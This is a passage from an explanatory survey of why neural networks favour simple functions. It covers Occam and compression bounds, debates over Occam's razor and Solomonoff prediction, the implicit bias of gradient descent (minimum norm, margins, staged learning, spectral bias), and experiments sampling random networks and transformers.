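plus a small term that shrinks as *m* grows. This can be much better than the limit for any single function. If 1,024 functions fit and each has a probability of 2^(−30), then *P*(*S*) is at least 2^(−20), which saves ten bits.

On this view, the volume hypothesis follows from simplicity bias combined with a simple target. Pakman and colleagues argue that volume cannot be the more basic explanation, because whether a weight setting predicts well depends on the target as well as on the network and the training set. The argument applies only to random draws. Whether gradient descent picks functions in similar proportions has to be tested experimentally.

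### The case that real data are simple

Goldblum and colleagues argue that networks work on so many problems because real data are compressible and networks prefer compressible solutions. To test whether real data are compressible, they used trained networks to compress the labels of real datasets. A classifier gives each possible label a probability *p*, and a standard coding method then uses about log₂(1/*p*) bits to encode the true label, so labels that the network predicts confidently and correctly need almost no bits. The total size also has to include the network's own compressed weights and the decoding program. Even so, the total was well below the size of a direct list of the labels for most of the tables of data they tried and for two collections of small photographs. Random labels could almost never be compressed this much.

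They then took tabular data on subjects such as airline delays and advertising clicks, turned each column into a pixel, and trained networks designed for photographs on the resulting images. The networks predicted well even though the images had no meaningful spatial layout. The error limits calculated from the networks' compressed size were close to the measured test errors.

These results rule out patternless labels, but that is a weak conclusion. They are weaker evidence that data are simple independently of what networks can learn, because a network compresses labels well only after it has learned to predict them. The experiment with tables is more informative because it shows that a bias useful for photographs also helps on unrelated problems.

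Wilson concludes from this work that models should have soft biases, which penalise some functions, rather than hard biases, which exclude them. His main example is a polynomial with powers of *x* up to 15 and a penalty that grows with the power. If the data lie on a straight line, the fit with the smallest penalty is a straight line, and the model uses higher powers only when the data require them. Wilson compared this polynomial with a quadratic and with an unpenalised polynomial of degree 15, on three target functions and with varying amounts of data. The penalised polynomial performed at least as well as the others every time. A similar polynomial of degree 150 can fit pure noise perfectly and still give sensible curves for structured data, so neural networks are not the only models that can memorise noise.

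Goldblum and colleagues applied the same principle to image recognition. They mixed the outputs of a small network and a large one, and penalised reliance on the large one. The small network did better on small datasets and the large one did better on a large dataset, while the mixture performed well on both kinds.

A soft bias can also favour a particular regularity that the designer expects. In *Softly Induced Functional Simplicity*, Glowacki (2026) trained networks to distinguish two kinds of particle jet, the sprays of particles that a collision produces. One version was penalised during training if its output changed when the same jet was described from the viewpoint of a moving observer. Both versions classified about 94% of ordinary test jets correctly. On a very different kind of jet, the penalised version scored 0.53 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5, and the other scored 0.42.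 The gain is modest, rests on three training runs per version, and came from a symmetry already known from physics. It supports soft biases in general more than it supports a bias towards short descriptions.

### Error limits for large networks

The Occam bound becomes practical if *P*(*f*) is based on the size of a compressed file. Wilson's recipe is to train a network by any method, compress it, count the bits, and enter that number and the training error into the formula. He reports that in 2022 Lotfi and colleagues showed, with at least 95% probability, that a network with millions of weights had an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10.

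Such a limit requires extreme compression. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so even with a perfect fit, the Occam bound gives a limit of 16.6% only if the network's description is at most about 12,000 bits (1.5 kilobytes). The limit applies to the network that the compressed file encodes, which may differ from the one that ordinary training produces.

By 2025, researchers had extended these methods to language models with billions of weights. The simple bound assumes that examples are independent and that the loss has a maximum, but the words of a text depend on each other and the usual loss for language models has no maximum. According to Wilson, the adapted bounds are non-vacuous, meaning that they rule out at least some bad performance, and recent ones become tighter as models grow, which he attributes to larger models being more compressible after training. However, Sterkenburg and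 colleagues describe bounds based on the size of the weights as typically vacuous for networks that fit their training data perfectly.

A compression bound guarantees a limit on a network's error after training. It explains why a network that fits the data and compresses well should also predict well, but not why training produced a compressible network.

### The dispute over Occam's razor

Critics of Occam's razor object first that simplicity depends on the language of description. The usual reply is that changing the language adds at most a constant to the description length. Whether that constant matters depends on the number of examples. In the Occam bound, a translator of 1,000 bits adds about 69 percentage points to the limit on error with 1,000 examples, but only 0.07 points with a million. Proponents can add that a neural network's architecture and distribution of random weights fix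 *P*(*f*) before any data arrive, so nobody can choose the language to suit the data. This makes the bias definite, but Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that the language is itself part of the inductive bias, so one still has to explain why functions that are simple in that language should be correct.

Pedro Domingos made a broader attack in *The Role of Occam's Razor in Knowledge Discovery* (1999), rejecting the claim that simpler models are generally more accurate. He still accepted simplicity as a goal in its own right, since people understand simple models more easily. On his reading, theorems like the Occam bound give a stronger guarantee when a learner considers fewer hypotheses, whether or not those hypotheses are simple. An undated note, *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs*, illustrates this with a set of rules that mostly have enormous serial numbers and must therefore be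 very long programs. The guarantee still holds because the set is small. Herrmann, in *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor*, uses the same kind of reasoning against a much-cited 1987 theorem by Blumer and colleagues, and claims to derive "Anti-Occam" algorithms that favour the most complex hypotheses and learn just as efficiently.

Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, reply that Herrmann leaves out key elements of the original definition, and that restoring them makes Anti-Occam algorithms impossible. The bound supports part of each position. Suppose someone writes down a million random functions of seven inputs before seeing any data. Almost all of them need about 128 bits to describe in an ordinary language, but given the list, 20 bits are enough to identify any one of them. So the bound is tighter for functions with shorter descriptions, but it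 doesn't determine which functions those are. Whether a list is useful depends on the target, and a random list is useless in practice because it almost certainly doesn't contain the target.

In *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg (2023) defends a version of the razor that needs no such fact. It builds on the classical theorem about limited sets of functions, which holds whatever the world is like. He measures the simplicity of a whole class of functions by its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way, with a smaller number meaning a simpler class. The number of adjustable parameters is a poor substitute, because the family of waves sin(α*x*) has only one parameter but an infinite VC dimension. A simple class may still contain no good function, and only prior knowledge can guard against that. Sterkenburg's defence also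 does not help with networks that can memorise random labels.

For those networks, Wilson relies on the Occam and PAC-Bayes bounds, which do apply to individual functions. Sterkenburg and colleagues answer that these bounds are tight only if the functions that fit the data have large weights in the prior, which is an assumption about the data. Wilson doesn't deny this, and cites work by Goldblum and colleagues as evidence that the assumption is true. So they disagree more about whether "Occam's razor" is a fair name for an empirical claim than about the mathematics.

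Solomonoff's theory of prediction appears to avoid any such claim. His ideal predictor averages the forecasts of a vast set of hypotheses, giving each a weight *w* that is larger if its program is shorter. A predictor's loss is the sum of ln(1/*q*), where *q* is the probability it gave to each outcome that occurred. On any sequence of data, however long, the ideal predictor's loss is at most ln(1/*w*) greater than that of a hypothesis with weight *w*, because the predictor gives the data at least *w* times the probability that the hypothesis does. For a 20-bit program, the difference never exceeds 14.

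In *Solomonoff induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) argues that the preference for short programs contributes nothing to this guarantee. It is enough that every hypothesis has some positive weight. The weights may determine how soon the predictor succeeds, but favoring short programs speeds this up only if the true hypothesis has a short program, which is the assumption that the theory was meant to avoid.

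The ideal predictor also cannot be computed. For any computable predictor, a program can generate a sequence that defeats it by always choosing a next bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most one half. Defenders therefore treat Solomonoff's predictor as a standard to approximate. Neth objects in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) that different computable approximations do not always converge on the same predictions, so defenders who rely on them can no longer say that more data will correct for the choice of language. Sterkenburg adds that every computable method approximates the ideal for some choice of universal computer, so the advice to approximate it rules out no computable method. He thinks the bias that Mingard and colleagues found in random networks may be significant, but only as a starting point for asking which kinds of data it suits.

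The claim that the world is simple also risks circularity. Sterkenburg and colleagues accept that the success of machine learning might be evidence for the claim, but then the claim can't also explain that success. They consider several ways to avoid this problem. Chen (2025) treats the simplicity of natural laws as a basic principle of reasoning with no deeper justification. Another possibility is that people create some of the simplicity themselves through the way they collect, classify and label data. A third option is to give up the general claim and study one kind of data at a time. For example, Batterman and Woodward (2025) trace the success of networks on photographs to specific statistical patterns among the pixels. Researchers can measure such patterns without training a network, so this explanation isn't circular, but a result about photographs may not extend to other data. Teney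 and colleagues (2025) argued that the usual bias of ReLU networks is nearly ideal for classifying images but a poor match for some other tasks, including learning from tables.

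## Why gradient descent learns simple solutions first

Guess and check draws its weights at random, without using the data. Gradient descent starts from one random setting of the weights, and each step changes them in the direction that most quickly reduces the loss. The loss is a measure of error that varies smoothly with the weights. Many settings may reduce it to zero, and the one that training reaches depends on the starting point and the path. In some simple models, researchers can calculate the path exactly.

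### Smallest norm and largest margin

Suppose a model has two weights and has to satisfy one equation, *x*₁ + 2*x*₂ = 5. Infinitely many pairs do, including (5, 0), (0, 2.5) and (1, 2). If the loss is half the squared error, its gradient is the error, *x*₁ + 2*x*₂ − 5, times the vector (1, 2), so every update is a multiple of (1, 2). Starting from (0, 0), gradient descent can therefore only reach points of the form (*t*, 2*t*), and the only one that satisfies the equation is (1, 2). This is also the solution nearest to the start, with a norm of √5. More generally, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) note in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that for any linear model with a squared loss and too few examples to determine the weights, gradient descent started from zero converges to the solution with the smallest norm.

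The result depends on the starting point. From (3, −1), gradient descent ends at (3.8, 0.6), which has a norm of 3.85. The result also depends on the method, since a rule that always moved both weights by the same amount would go from zero to (5/3, 5/3). A small norm is only one kind of simplicity. The solution (0, 2.5) ignores the first input, so it is simpler by another measure, but gradient descent from zero doesn't find it.

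Classifiers usually train on the logistic loss, which keeps falling as the score for the correct class rises but never reaches zero. If a flat boundary can separate the two classes, scaling up the weights that define it always lowers the loss, so gradient descent increases the weights forever. Only their direction affects the predicted class. Soudry and colleagues proved that this direction converges to that of the maximum-margin boundary, which keeps the nearest training examples as far away as possible.

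This happens because each example's contribution to the gradient is roughly proportional to e^(−score). An example with a score of 10 contributes about 22,000 times as much as one with a score of 20. As the weights grow, the examples nearest the boundary dominate, and the weight vector turns into a combination of those examples, the condition that defines the maximum-margin boundary. Unlike the smallest-norm result, the theorem holds for any starting point if the steps are small enough.

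Convergence is extremely slow. After *t* steps the loss is of order 1/*t*, but the distance from the maximum-margin direction is usually of order 1/log *t*, so halving that distance means squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. Soudry and colleagues suggest that this is why predictions can keep improving long after the training error has reached zero. The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) links the theorem to test error through standard bounds for classifiers with large margins. According to *Position* (2026), Lyu and Li extended the result to some deep networks in 2020 and saw margins grow during training on MNIST handwritten digits and CIFAR images.

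### Learning one component at a time

These two results concern where training ends. The order in which a network learns is easiest to calculate for a linear network, in which each unit outputs a weighted sum of its inputs. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) showed in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks* that a two-layer linear network learns differently from a one-layer network, even though it can't represent any additional functions.

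Any linear map splits into components, each turning one direction of the input into one direction of the output with a certain strength, called a singular value. Saxe and colleagues assumed that the input directions are uncorrelated and equally variable, and that the initial weights line up with the components. Under these assumptions, the network learns each component independently. Let *s* be the strength of one component in the data, *a* and *b* the weights that carry it through the first and second layers, and *u* = *ab* the strength the network has learned so far. The loss for this component is (*s* − *ab*)²/2.

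1. With infinitesimal steps, *a* changes at the rate *b*(*s* − *ab*), and *b* at the rate *a*(*s* − *ab*). Each layer learns slowly while the other layer's weight is small.
2. The product *u* therefore changes at the rate (*a*² + *b*²)(*s* − *u*).
3. If *a* and *b* start out equal, they stay equal, and *a*² and *b*² are both *u*. This gives

d*u*/d*t* = 2*u*(*s* − *u*)

While *u* is small, it grows exponentially at a rate of 2*s*. Starting from *u*₀, it reaches half its final value after about ln(*s*/*u*₀)/(2*s*). The logarithm varies little, so this time is roughly proportional to 1/*s*. If components of strength 4 and 1 both start at one millionth, they are half learned at times 1.9 and 6.9, a ratio of 3.6. The ratio approaches 4 as the starting value shrinks. The table gives the share of each component learned by a given time, calculated from the equation. The last column is for a one-layer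 network that starts from zero.

| Time | Two layers, strength 4 | Two layers, strength 1 | One layer, either strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07% | 0.0007% | 63% |
| 2 | 69% | 0.005% | 86% |
| 3 | 99.98% | 0.04% | 95% |
| 5 | 100% | 2% | 99% |
| 7 | 100% | 55% | 99.9% |
| 9 | 100% | 98% | 99.99% |

In a one-layer network, a component's learned strength *w* changes at the rate *s* − *w*, where *s* is its final value, so every component completes the same fraction of its growth in the same time. A two-layer network trained on the same data learns the components in stages because it multiplies two small weights together. The data still determine which component is learned first.

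The exact solution requires a special starting point, but Saxe and colleagues found that it also approximates learning in linear networks that start with small random weights. It also approximated learning in a network of nonlinear tanh units on one task, which had 32 items with features generated by a branching tree. They warn that this agreement probably depends on the task.

Between two bursts of learning, the network sits close to a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss can still fall in some direction. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) describes how the wait near each saddle point grows with the logarithm of 1/(initial size), while the time needed to move to the next one hardly depends on the initial size. During each wait, the network implements the strongest components and almost nothing of the rest.

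### Low rank and the dispute over norms

The rank of a linear map is the number of its components with non-zero strength, so a network that adds components one at a time should stop at a low rank if a low-rank map fits the data. The usual test is matrix completion, in which a learner is given some entries of a table and must fill in the rest, as in predicting film ratings. A 20 × 20 table has 400 entries, but if its rank is 2, only 76 numbers can vary freely, according to the lecture text *Compressive Sensing* (2026). The learner represents the table as a product of two matrices large enough to allow any rank, and trains them with gradient descent.

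In 2017, Gunasekar and colleagues showed experimentally that gradient descent from small weights tends to find low-rank tables even when the loss does not reward low rank. They conjectured that it minimises the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values. If so, one could predict the result without following the training, as in the example with two weights. *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* (2019) cast doubt on the conjecture, because gradient descent on products of matrices recovered low-rank tables better than direct minimisation of the nuclear norm did, and it favoured low rank more strongly when the product had more matrices.

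Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, refuted the general claim with a 2 × 2 table. The top-right and bottom-left entries are 1, the bottom-right entry is 0, and the top-left entry *w* is missing. At *w* = 0 both singular values are 1, and their sum, the nuclear norm, is at its minimum of 2. At *w* = 10 the singular values are about 10.1 and 0.1, so the table is much closer to rank 1, but its nuclear norm is 10.2. Razin and Cohen proved that, with probability at least one half, training drives *w* towards infinity, however small the initial weights. Every norm of the table then grows without limit while the table approaches rank 1.

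Every table that fits has a determinant of *w* × 0 − 1 × 1 = −1. If the two matrices start out balanced (roughly, equal in size), training with infinitesimal steps never changes the sign of the determinant. A table that starts with a positive determinant can therefore never fit exactly, and it can only get closer if *w* grows as the bottom-right entry shrinks.

Li, Luo and Lyu (2020) showed in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* that, under certain assumptions, gradient descent from infinitesimal weights is equivalent to greedy low-rank learning. This procedure starts by searching for a good rank-1 fit and raises the rank only when it can't improve the fit at the current rank. They also constructed counterexamples to the conjecture that gradient descent finds the solution with the smallest nuclear norm.

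Whether matrix factorization minimises rank or nuclear norm depends partly on which entries are observed. Bai, Zhao and Zhang (2024), in *Connectivity Shapes Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization Models for Matrix Completion*, call observations connected if one can get from any observed entry to any other by moving along rows and columns between observed entries. With connected observations, their models consistently found the lowest rank. With disconnected ones, training splits into independent problems, and the models generally minimised neither rank nor nuclear norm, except that they minimised the nuclear norm when each separate group formed a complete block. For instance, in a 3 × 3 table with a known 2 × 2 block in one corner and one known entry in the opposite corner, the model found the smallest nuclear norm but not the lowest rank. When one more known entry connected the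 two groups, it found the lowest rank.

The low-rank bias also depends on the training method. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, found that gradient descent and the Muon optimiser preserve this bias, but the widely used Adam optimiser does not.

### From saddle to saddle

*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks* (2021) conjectures that a deep linear network with tiny initial weights behaves first like a network of width 1, then like one of width 2, and so on until it fits the data. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2026) extend this idea beyond linear networks in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*.

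The solutions of a narrow network are also present in a wider one. If a network with one hidden unit has reached its lowest possible loss, adding a second unit with all its weights at zero doesn't change the output. In the architectures considered here, the new unit's weights also have zero gradient, because the gradient of its incoming weights is proportional to its outgoing weights and vice versa. The gradient of the whole wider network is therefore zero. If two units could fit the data better than one, this point is usually a saddle.

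Invariant manifolds connect these saddles. An invariant manifold is a set of weight settings that training cannot leave once inside. For example, two units with identical weights get identical gradients, so they remain identical and act as a single unit. If a small disturbance at a one-unit saddle frees exactly one additional unit, training moves along the manifold of two-unit solutions until it reaches the best of them or gets stuck at another saddle. The loss barely changes near each saddle and drops quickly between them.

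What counts as a unit depends on the architecture:

- In a linear network, it is one component of the map, so the rank increases.
- In a ReLU network, it is a hidden unit, which adds a kink to an otherwise straight function.
- In a convolutional network, it is a kernel, a small filter that the network applies at every position of an image.
- In an attention network, the kind used in transformers, it is a head, which combines information from different positions in the input.

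"Simple" therefore means expressible with few units of that architecture, and a function may be simple for one architecture and complex for another.

Training follows the saddles and manifolds only if one unit or direction grows much faster than the rest. Zhang, Saxe and Latham identify two ways this can happen. In linear networks, the data cause it, because stronger components grow faster, as in the table above. In a simplified form of attention, it results from the random initial weights, because growth resembles the equation d*v*/d*t* = *v*², in which a small lead becomes a large one. If two heads start at 0.01 and 0.009, the second has only reached 0.08 when the first reaches 1.

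The two mechanisms lead to different predictions, which simulations confirmed. Widening a linear network hardly changes its loss curve, but adding heads to the attention model shortens the plateaus because it brings the largest starting values closer together. When all components have the same strength, the linear network learns everything in one jump, with no intermediate plateaus, but the attention model still learns in stages.

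The results on saddles and manifolds cover deep networks, but the analysis of the path covers only particular kinds of two-layer models, and parts of it are heuristic. Other proofs cover individual cases. *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (2026) proves that two ReLU units with small initial weights first turn towards a common direction and then grow together towards a saddle, where they act as a single unit. *Focus and Dilution* (2026) derives similar stages for a model of attention.

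In *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026) studied how deep ReLU networks escape the first saddle, where all weights are zero. They proved that in the fastest direction of escape, the later layers are close to rank 1. In layer *ℓ*, the largest singular value exceeds the others by a factor that grows at least in proportion to *ℓ*^(1/4). This guarantee is weak, since doubling the factor takes 16 times as many layers. The effect was clearer when they trained a six-layer network on MNIST. After the first saddle, one singular value dominated in every layer, especially in layers 4 to 6, and a second emerged towards the end of training.

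The early layers can have higher rank. Bantzis and colleagues placed eight points evenly around a circle and gave them alternating labels. A three-layer network with rank-1 weights can escape the first saddle at a speed of at most 0.414, but a rank-2 first layer allows a speed of 0.5. Wider networks found this faster route more often. The behavior at later saddles is still a conjecture.

### Targets that a network can learn in steps

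The number of units says nothing about how hard it is to find the inputs that matter. Suppose a network receives *d* inputs, each −1 or +1, and the target depends on only four of them, *z*₁ to *z*₄. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, compare two targets of this kind:

- the staircase *z*₁ + *z*₁*z*₂ + *z*₁*z*₂*z*₃ + *z*₁*z*₂*z*₃*z*₄
- the single product *z*₁*z*₂*z*₃*z*₄, which is the parity of the four inputs

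The network learns the staircase much sooner than the single product, even though the staircase has the longer formula. The staircase's first term gives the network an immediate signal about *z*₁. Once the network responds to *z*₁, the second term provides a clear signal about *z*₂, and so on. No group of fewer than four inputs is correlated with the single product, so the network has to find all four together.

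Abbe and colleagues measure this difference with leap complexity. A target's leap is the largest number of new inputs that any one term introduces when the terms are ordered to keep that number as small as possible. It is 1 for the staircase and 4 for the single product. They conjecture that a target with leap *L* on *d* inputs takes about *d*^(*L*−1) steps of stochastic gradient descent to learn, or about *d* steps if *L* is 1. With 100 inputs, that is on the order of 100 steps for the staircase and a million for the product, ignoring constants and logarithms. Each plateau in the loss corresponds to the search for the next group of inputs.

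They proved a version of this for a two-layer network with normally distributed inputs, a restricted class of targets and a modified training procedure that trains one layer at a time. Each step uses a new example, so the result doesn't cover repeated passes over a fixed training set. The stage-by-stage part of the proof also requires each leap to be at least as large as the one before.

A function that is simple to state can still be hard to learn. Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026), in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, give the example of the parity of *k* inputs out of *D*. Once the relevant inputs are known, a network can compute the parity with a number of units proportional to *k*, however large *D* is. But to find those inputs from gradients with a fixed amount of noise, the network must start with a variety of units that grows at least as fast as *D*^(*k*−2).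 Gradient descent thus favours functions that it can build up in small steps, which may exclude some functions with short programs.

### Spectral bias

Saddle-to-saddle learning usually starts from small initial weights. Very wide networks with initial weights of ordinary size learn differently, but also in a preferred order. Each weight moves so little during training that its effect on the output stays nearly constant, which makes it possible to calculate how the errors decay.

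1. Let *K*(*x*, *x*′) be the rate at which correcting an error on the input *x*′ changes the output for *x*. This function is the neural tangent kernel. It is large when the same weights affect both outputs in the same way, which is usually the case for similar inputs.
2. List the errors on all training examples as a vector *r*, and the values of *K* for all pairs of examples as a matrix. With infinitesimal steps, d*r*/d*t* = −*Kr*.
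3. Split *r* into the eigenvectors of *K*, which are patterns of error that keep their shape as they shrink. A pattern with eigenvalue *λ* decays as e^(−*λt*).

For example, *K* might be 1 between each of two similar inputs and itself, and 0.9 between the two inputs. If the network's output is too low by 1 for both, correcting either error also reduces the other, and the errors shrink at a rate of 1.9. If one output is too high by 1 and the other too low by 1, the corrections nearly cancel, and the rate is only 0.1. The network therefore learns what the two inputs have in common 19 times as fast as the difference between them. Slowly varying functions have similar values at neighbouring inputs, so the network learns them first, a tendency called spectral bias.

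In *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning*, Cao, Fang and colleagues (2019) proved that training splits up in this way, and that smoother patterns are easier to learn when the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere. *Mathematical analysis of one-layer neural network with fixed biases* (2026) explicitly solves a one-layer model in which the highest frequency learned grows as the fourth root of the number of training steps, so doubling that frequency takes 16 times as many steps.

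The experiments preceded most of this theory. In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2018), Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues trained a ReLU network with six layers of 256 units on a sum of ten sine waves, with frequencies from 5 to 50 in steps of 5, sampled at 200 evenly spaced points. The network fitted the low frequencies first, even when the high-frequency waves were up to ten times as large. When they randomly changed the weights of a similar trained network, the high frequencies disappeared first. This suggests that functions with strong high frequencies occupy little of the weight space, so random weights and gradient descent appear to favour the same functions here.

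They also added waves to the labels of MNIST digits as noise. Low-frequency noise harmed predictions throughout training. With high-frequency noise, the error on held-out digits fell at first, while the network was learning the digits, then rose as it began to fit the noise. Learning simple patterns first therefore doesn't guarantee a simple function at the end, because a network trained long enough on data with complex noise learns the noise as well.

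Later work suggests that networks do not always learn low frequencies first. *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (2026) argues that very deep networks at criticality first learn the patterns along which the input data vary most. These are often low frequencies, but in one example with input features centred on another frequency, the network first learned frequencies near that one. The architecture also matters. *A Practitioner's Guide to Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) reports that these networks, which learn the shape of their activation functions, pick up high frequencies much sooner than standard ones, though their training can be less stable.

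A preference for low frequencies is a hindrance in scientific and engineering problems where fine detail matters, as *On the Convergence Behavior of Preconditioned Gradient Descent* (2026) points out. In image classification, the relationship between frequency and accuracy is more complicated. *Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs, 2021) found spectral bias in modern networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, changes that improved test accuracy tended to produce functions with higher frequencies overall but lower frequencies near the examples of each class.

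### Where the stages disappear

Most proofs of stage-like learning assume tiny initial weights, infinitesimal steps and either two layers or linear units. Of these assumptions, the size of the initial weights matters most. In the equation for *u*, components of strength 4 and 1 that both start at 0.5 grow immediately, without a plateau. Initial size can also affect the final solution. When Bai and colleagues filled in the missing entries of a 4 × 4 table that could have rank 3, small initial weights led to rank 3, while large ones almost always led to rank 4. With large random weights, a wide network behaves more like the kernel model, where every error pattern starts to decay at once. The network may still learn some patterns sooner than others, but its loss falls smoothly.

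Small initial weights are not strictly necessary for learning in stages. Zhang, Saxe and Latham found that a linear network with large initial weights of low rank also learns in stages, because it starts near an invariant manifold. Small weights are not always sufficient either. Networks of tanh units develop rank-1 weights early on, but rank-1 weights do not form an invariant manifold there, so nothing keeps training on the path to the next saddle. Training also has no intermediate stages if a single unit can fit the data, as in a linear network with one output.

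The assumption of infinitesimal steps without noise seems less important. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (Corlouer, Semler and colleagues, 2026) found that noise from random batches of data does not fundamentally change the sequence of stages, though the result covers only linear networks. Depth may make the theory more relevant to practice. Li and colleagues showed that with three or more layers, the low-rank bias of matrix products depends much less on tiny initial weights.

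*A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (2026) cites experiments that found stepwise loss curves in convolutional networks and vision transformers. The steps appeared as researchers varied the size of the initial weights or a related setting that controls how much the network's internal features change during training. These experiments show that practical architectures can learn in stages, but not that they usually do so with standard settings.

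## Experiments that measure and alter the bias of an architecture

Researchers study untrained networks to separate the effect of the architecture from the effects of training and data. They draw random weights, record which function the network computes, and repeat this many times, sometimes 10^8 or more. The fraction of draws that produce a function estimates its prior probability *P*(*f*), and a plot of probability against complexity shows whether simple functions take up more of the weight space than complex ones. Other experiments alter the bias, train the network, and check whether its predictions get worse.

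### The functions of random networks

Valle Pérez and colleagues sampled the network with seven inputs and two layers of 40 ReLUs, whose functions can each be written as a string of 128 bits. Some functions came up many times, although 10 billion draws would almost certainly never repeat a function if all 2^128 were equally likely. The function ranked *r* by frequency had a probability close to 1/(*r* ln 2^128), or about 1/(89*r*). This is a form of Zipf's law, which also describes how often words occur in a text. The formula has no adjustable constants and gives the most common function a probability of about 1.1% and the thousandth about 1 in 89,000.

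All the common functions had low Lempel-Ziv complexity. The pattern was much the same for Gaussian and uniform weights, and for other measures of complexity, including the size of the smallest logical formula and two measures related to sensitivity. Complex functions were more frequent in a network with two hidden layers than in a perceptron, probably because the perceptron cannot express most of them. Increasing the number of hidden layers from two to eight shifted the distribution back towards simple functions.

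Sampling gives reliable probabilities only for the most common functions. A function that appears once in 10^8 draws may have a true probability far below 10^(−8), so the researchers left such functions out of their plots. If Zipf's law holds at every rank, only about a million functions have a probability above 10^(−8), and together they account for about 16% of all draws. The estimate that probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude therefore relies on extending the law far beyond the data.

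Counting how often each labelling occurs is infeasible for images, because 1,000 images can be sorted into two classes in 2^1000 ways. Valle Pérez and colleagues instead calculated the probabilities from the bell-shaped distribution that holds for infinitely wide networks. They labelled 1,000 CIFAR-10 images using a four-layer convolutional network with 250 random weight settings, and found that less probable labellings had higher critical sample ratios.

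The researchers also calculated the probability that random weights reproduce the true labels of 10,000 images. This probability fell by many orders of magnitude as they replaced more of the labels with random ones, so the architecture suits real labels far better than noise. For a convolutional network, a PAC-Bayes bound based on these probabilities gave upper limits on the error of 13.4% on MNIST and 48.5% on CIFAR-10, both reduced to two classes. The measured errors were 2.3% and 32.0%. The limits depend heavily on the assumed variance of the random weights. Trained weights had a much smaller variance, and using it raised the limits above 50%.

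### Components that raise or lower complexity

Teney and colleagues sampled networks with two inputs from many architectures and scored them by frequency, polynomial order and compressibility. They varied the depth from one to six layers and multiplied the usual initial weights by up to 10 for ReLU networks and up to 50 for tanh networks.

Virtually all the random ReLU networks computed simple functions, whatever their depth and the size of their weights. Smooth variants of the ReLU, such as the GELU used in many language models, behaved almost the same way. With tanh, Gaussian or sine units, complexity rose sharply with depth and weight size. The difference arises because tripling a ReLU's total input only triples its output, so larger weights mostly stretch the function. The output of a tanh unit always stays between −1 and 1, so larger weights make its transition steeper until it resembles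 a sudden step. Many layers of these steps can produce a very irregular function.

Other components matter too:

- Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, kept complexity very low at any depth, because they let signals bypass the nonlinear units.
- Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals within each layer, removed the effect of weight size.
- Gating, which multiplies signals by each other, raised complexity even in ReLU networks.
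- Width made no difference, although a wider network can represent more functions.

Teney and colleagues conclude that simplicity bias is not a property of neural networks in general. They suggest that ReLUs, residual connections and layer normalisation became popular partly because they create this bias, whereas the usual explanation is mainly that they make training numerically stable. The experiments do not test their historical conjecture.

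For contrast, the researchers built an architecture whose weights directly set the strengths of waves of all frequencies. With random weights, it produces something like white noise. Gradient descent can train it like any other network, but the trained network was practically useless on new data. They also report that guess and check fails with this architecture, though it generalises with an ordinary network. So neither gradient descent nor fitting the data is enough for good predictions. The result is weaker evidence about ordinary deep networks, whose several layers can make gradient descent learn in stages.

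The complexity of an untrained network also helped to predict what it could learn. Teney and colleagues trained networks on lists of whole numbers from 0 to 15, with labels that depended on the remainder when the sum of the list was divided by 10, 7 or 4. A smaller divisor makes the label change more often as the sum grows. The ReLU network fitted the training data for all three divisors but generalised only for 10. Some networks with other units generalised for all three once the researchers multiplied each unit's input by a suitable constant, called a prefactor. For Gaussian units, the best prefactor was larger for smaller divisors. But some kinds of unit failed with every prefactor, so matching the network's overall complexity to the task's isn't sufficient.

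The prefactor also changed which cue a network used. In one task, each image showed a handwritten digit next to a coloured band, and both the digit and the colour predicted the label. Networks with a small prefactor took the shortcut of relying on the colour, and those with an intermediate prefactor were best at recognising the digit.

Teney and colleagues tested whether a network that starts out computing a complex function stays near it during training, which would mean that the starting point matters more than the architecture. They started an architecture biased towards simplicity from weights that gave a complex function, and training did not lead to a complex solution. This suggests that the architecture shapes the trained function as well as the untrained one.

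### Random transformers

Transformers contain many of the same components. Teney and colleagues gave random weights to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and prompted it with one random token (a word or part of a word). The model then generated 100 more tokens, always choosing the most probable next one. The average Lempel-Ziv complexity of 1,000 such sequences was fairly low. Replacing the model's GELUs with ReLUs lowered it further, while tanh and sine units raised it, as they had in the small networks.

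Always choosing the top token may encourage repetition, but the procedure was the same for every version, so it cannot explain the differences between kinds of unit. Goldblum and colleagues had already reported that untrained language models favour simple sequences.

Bhattamishra and colleagues compared random transformers with random LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a sequence one item at a time. The transformers were more strongly biased towards functions of low sensitivity. According to Mingard and colleagues, sensitivity correlated well with other measures of complexity in both architectures.

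### Weakening the bias of one network

Sampling shows that a bias exists, but some other property of the networks could explain their good predictions. Testing this requires changing the bias while keeping the rest of the network the same. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) used tanh units because the bias of ReLU networks hardly changes with the size of their weights.

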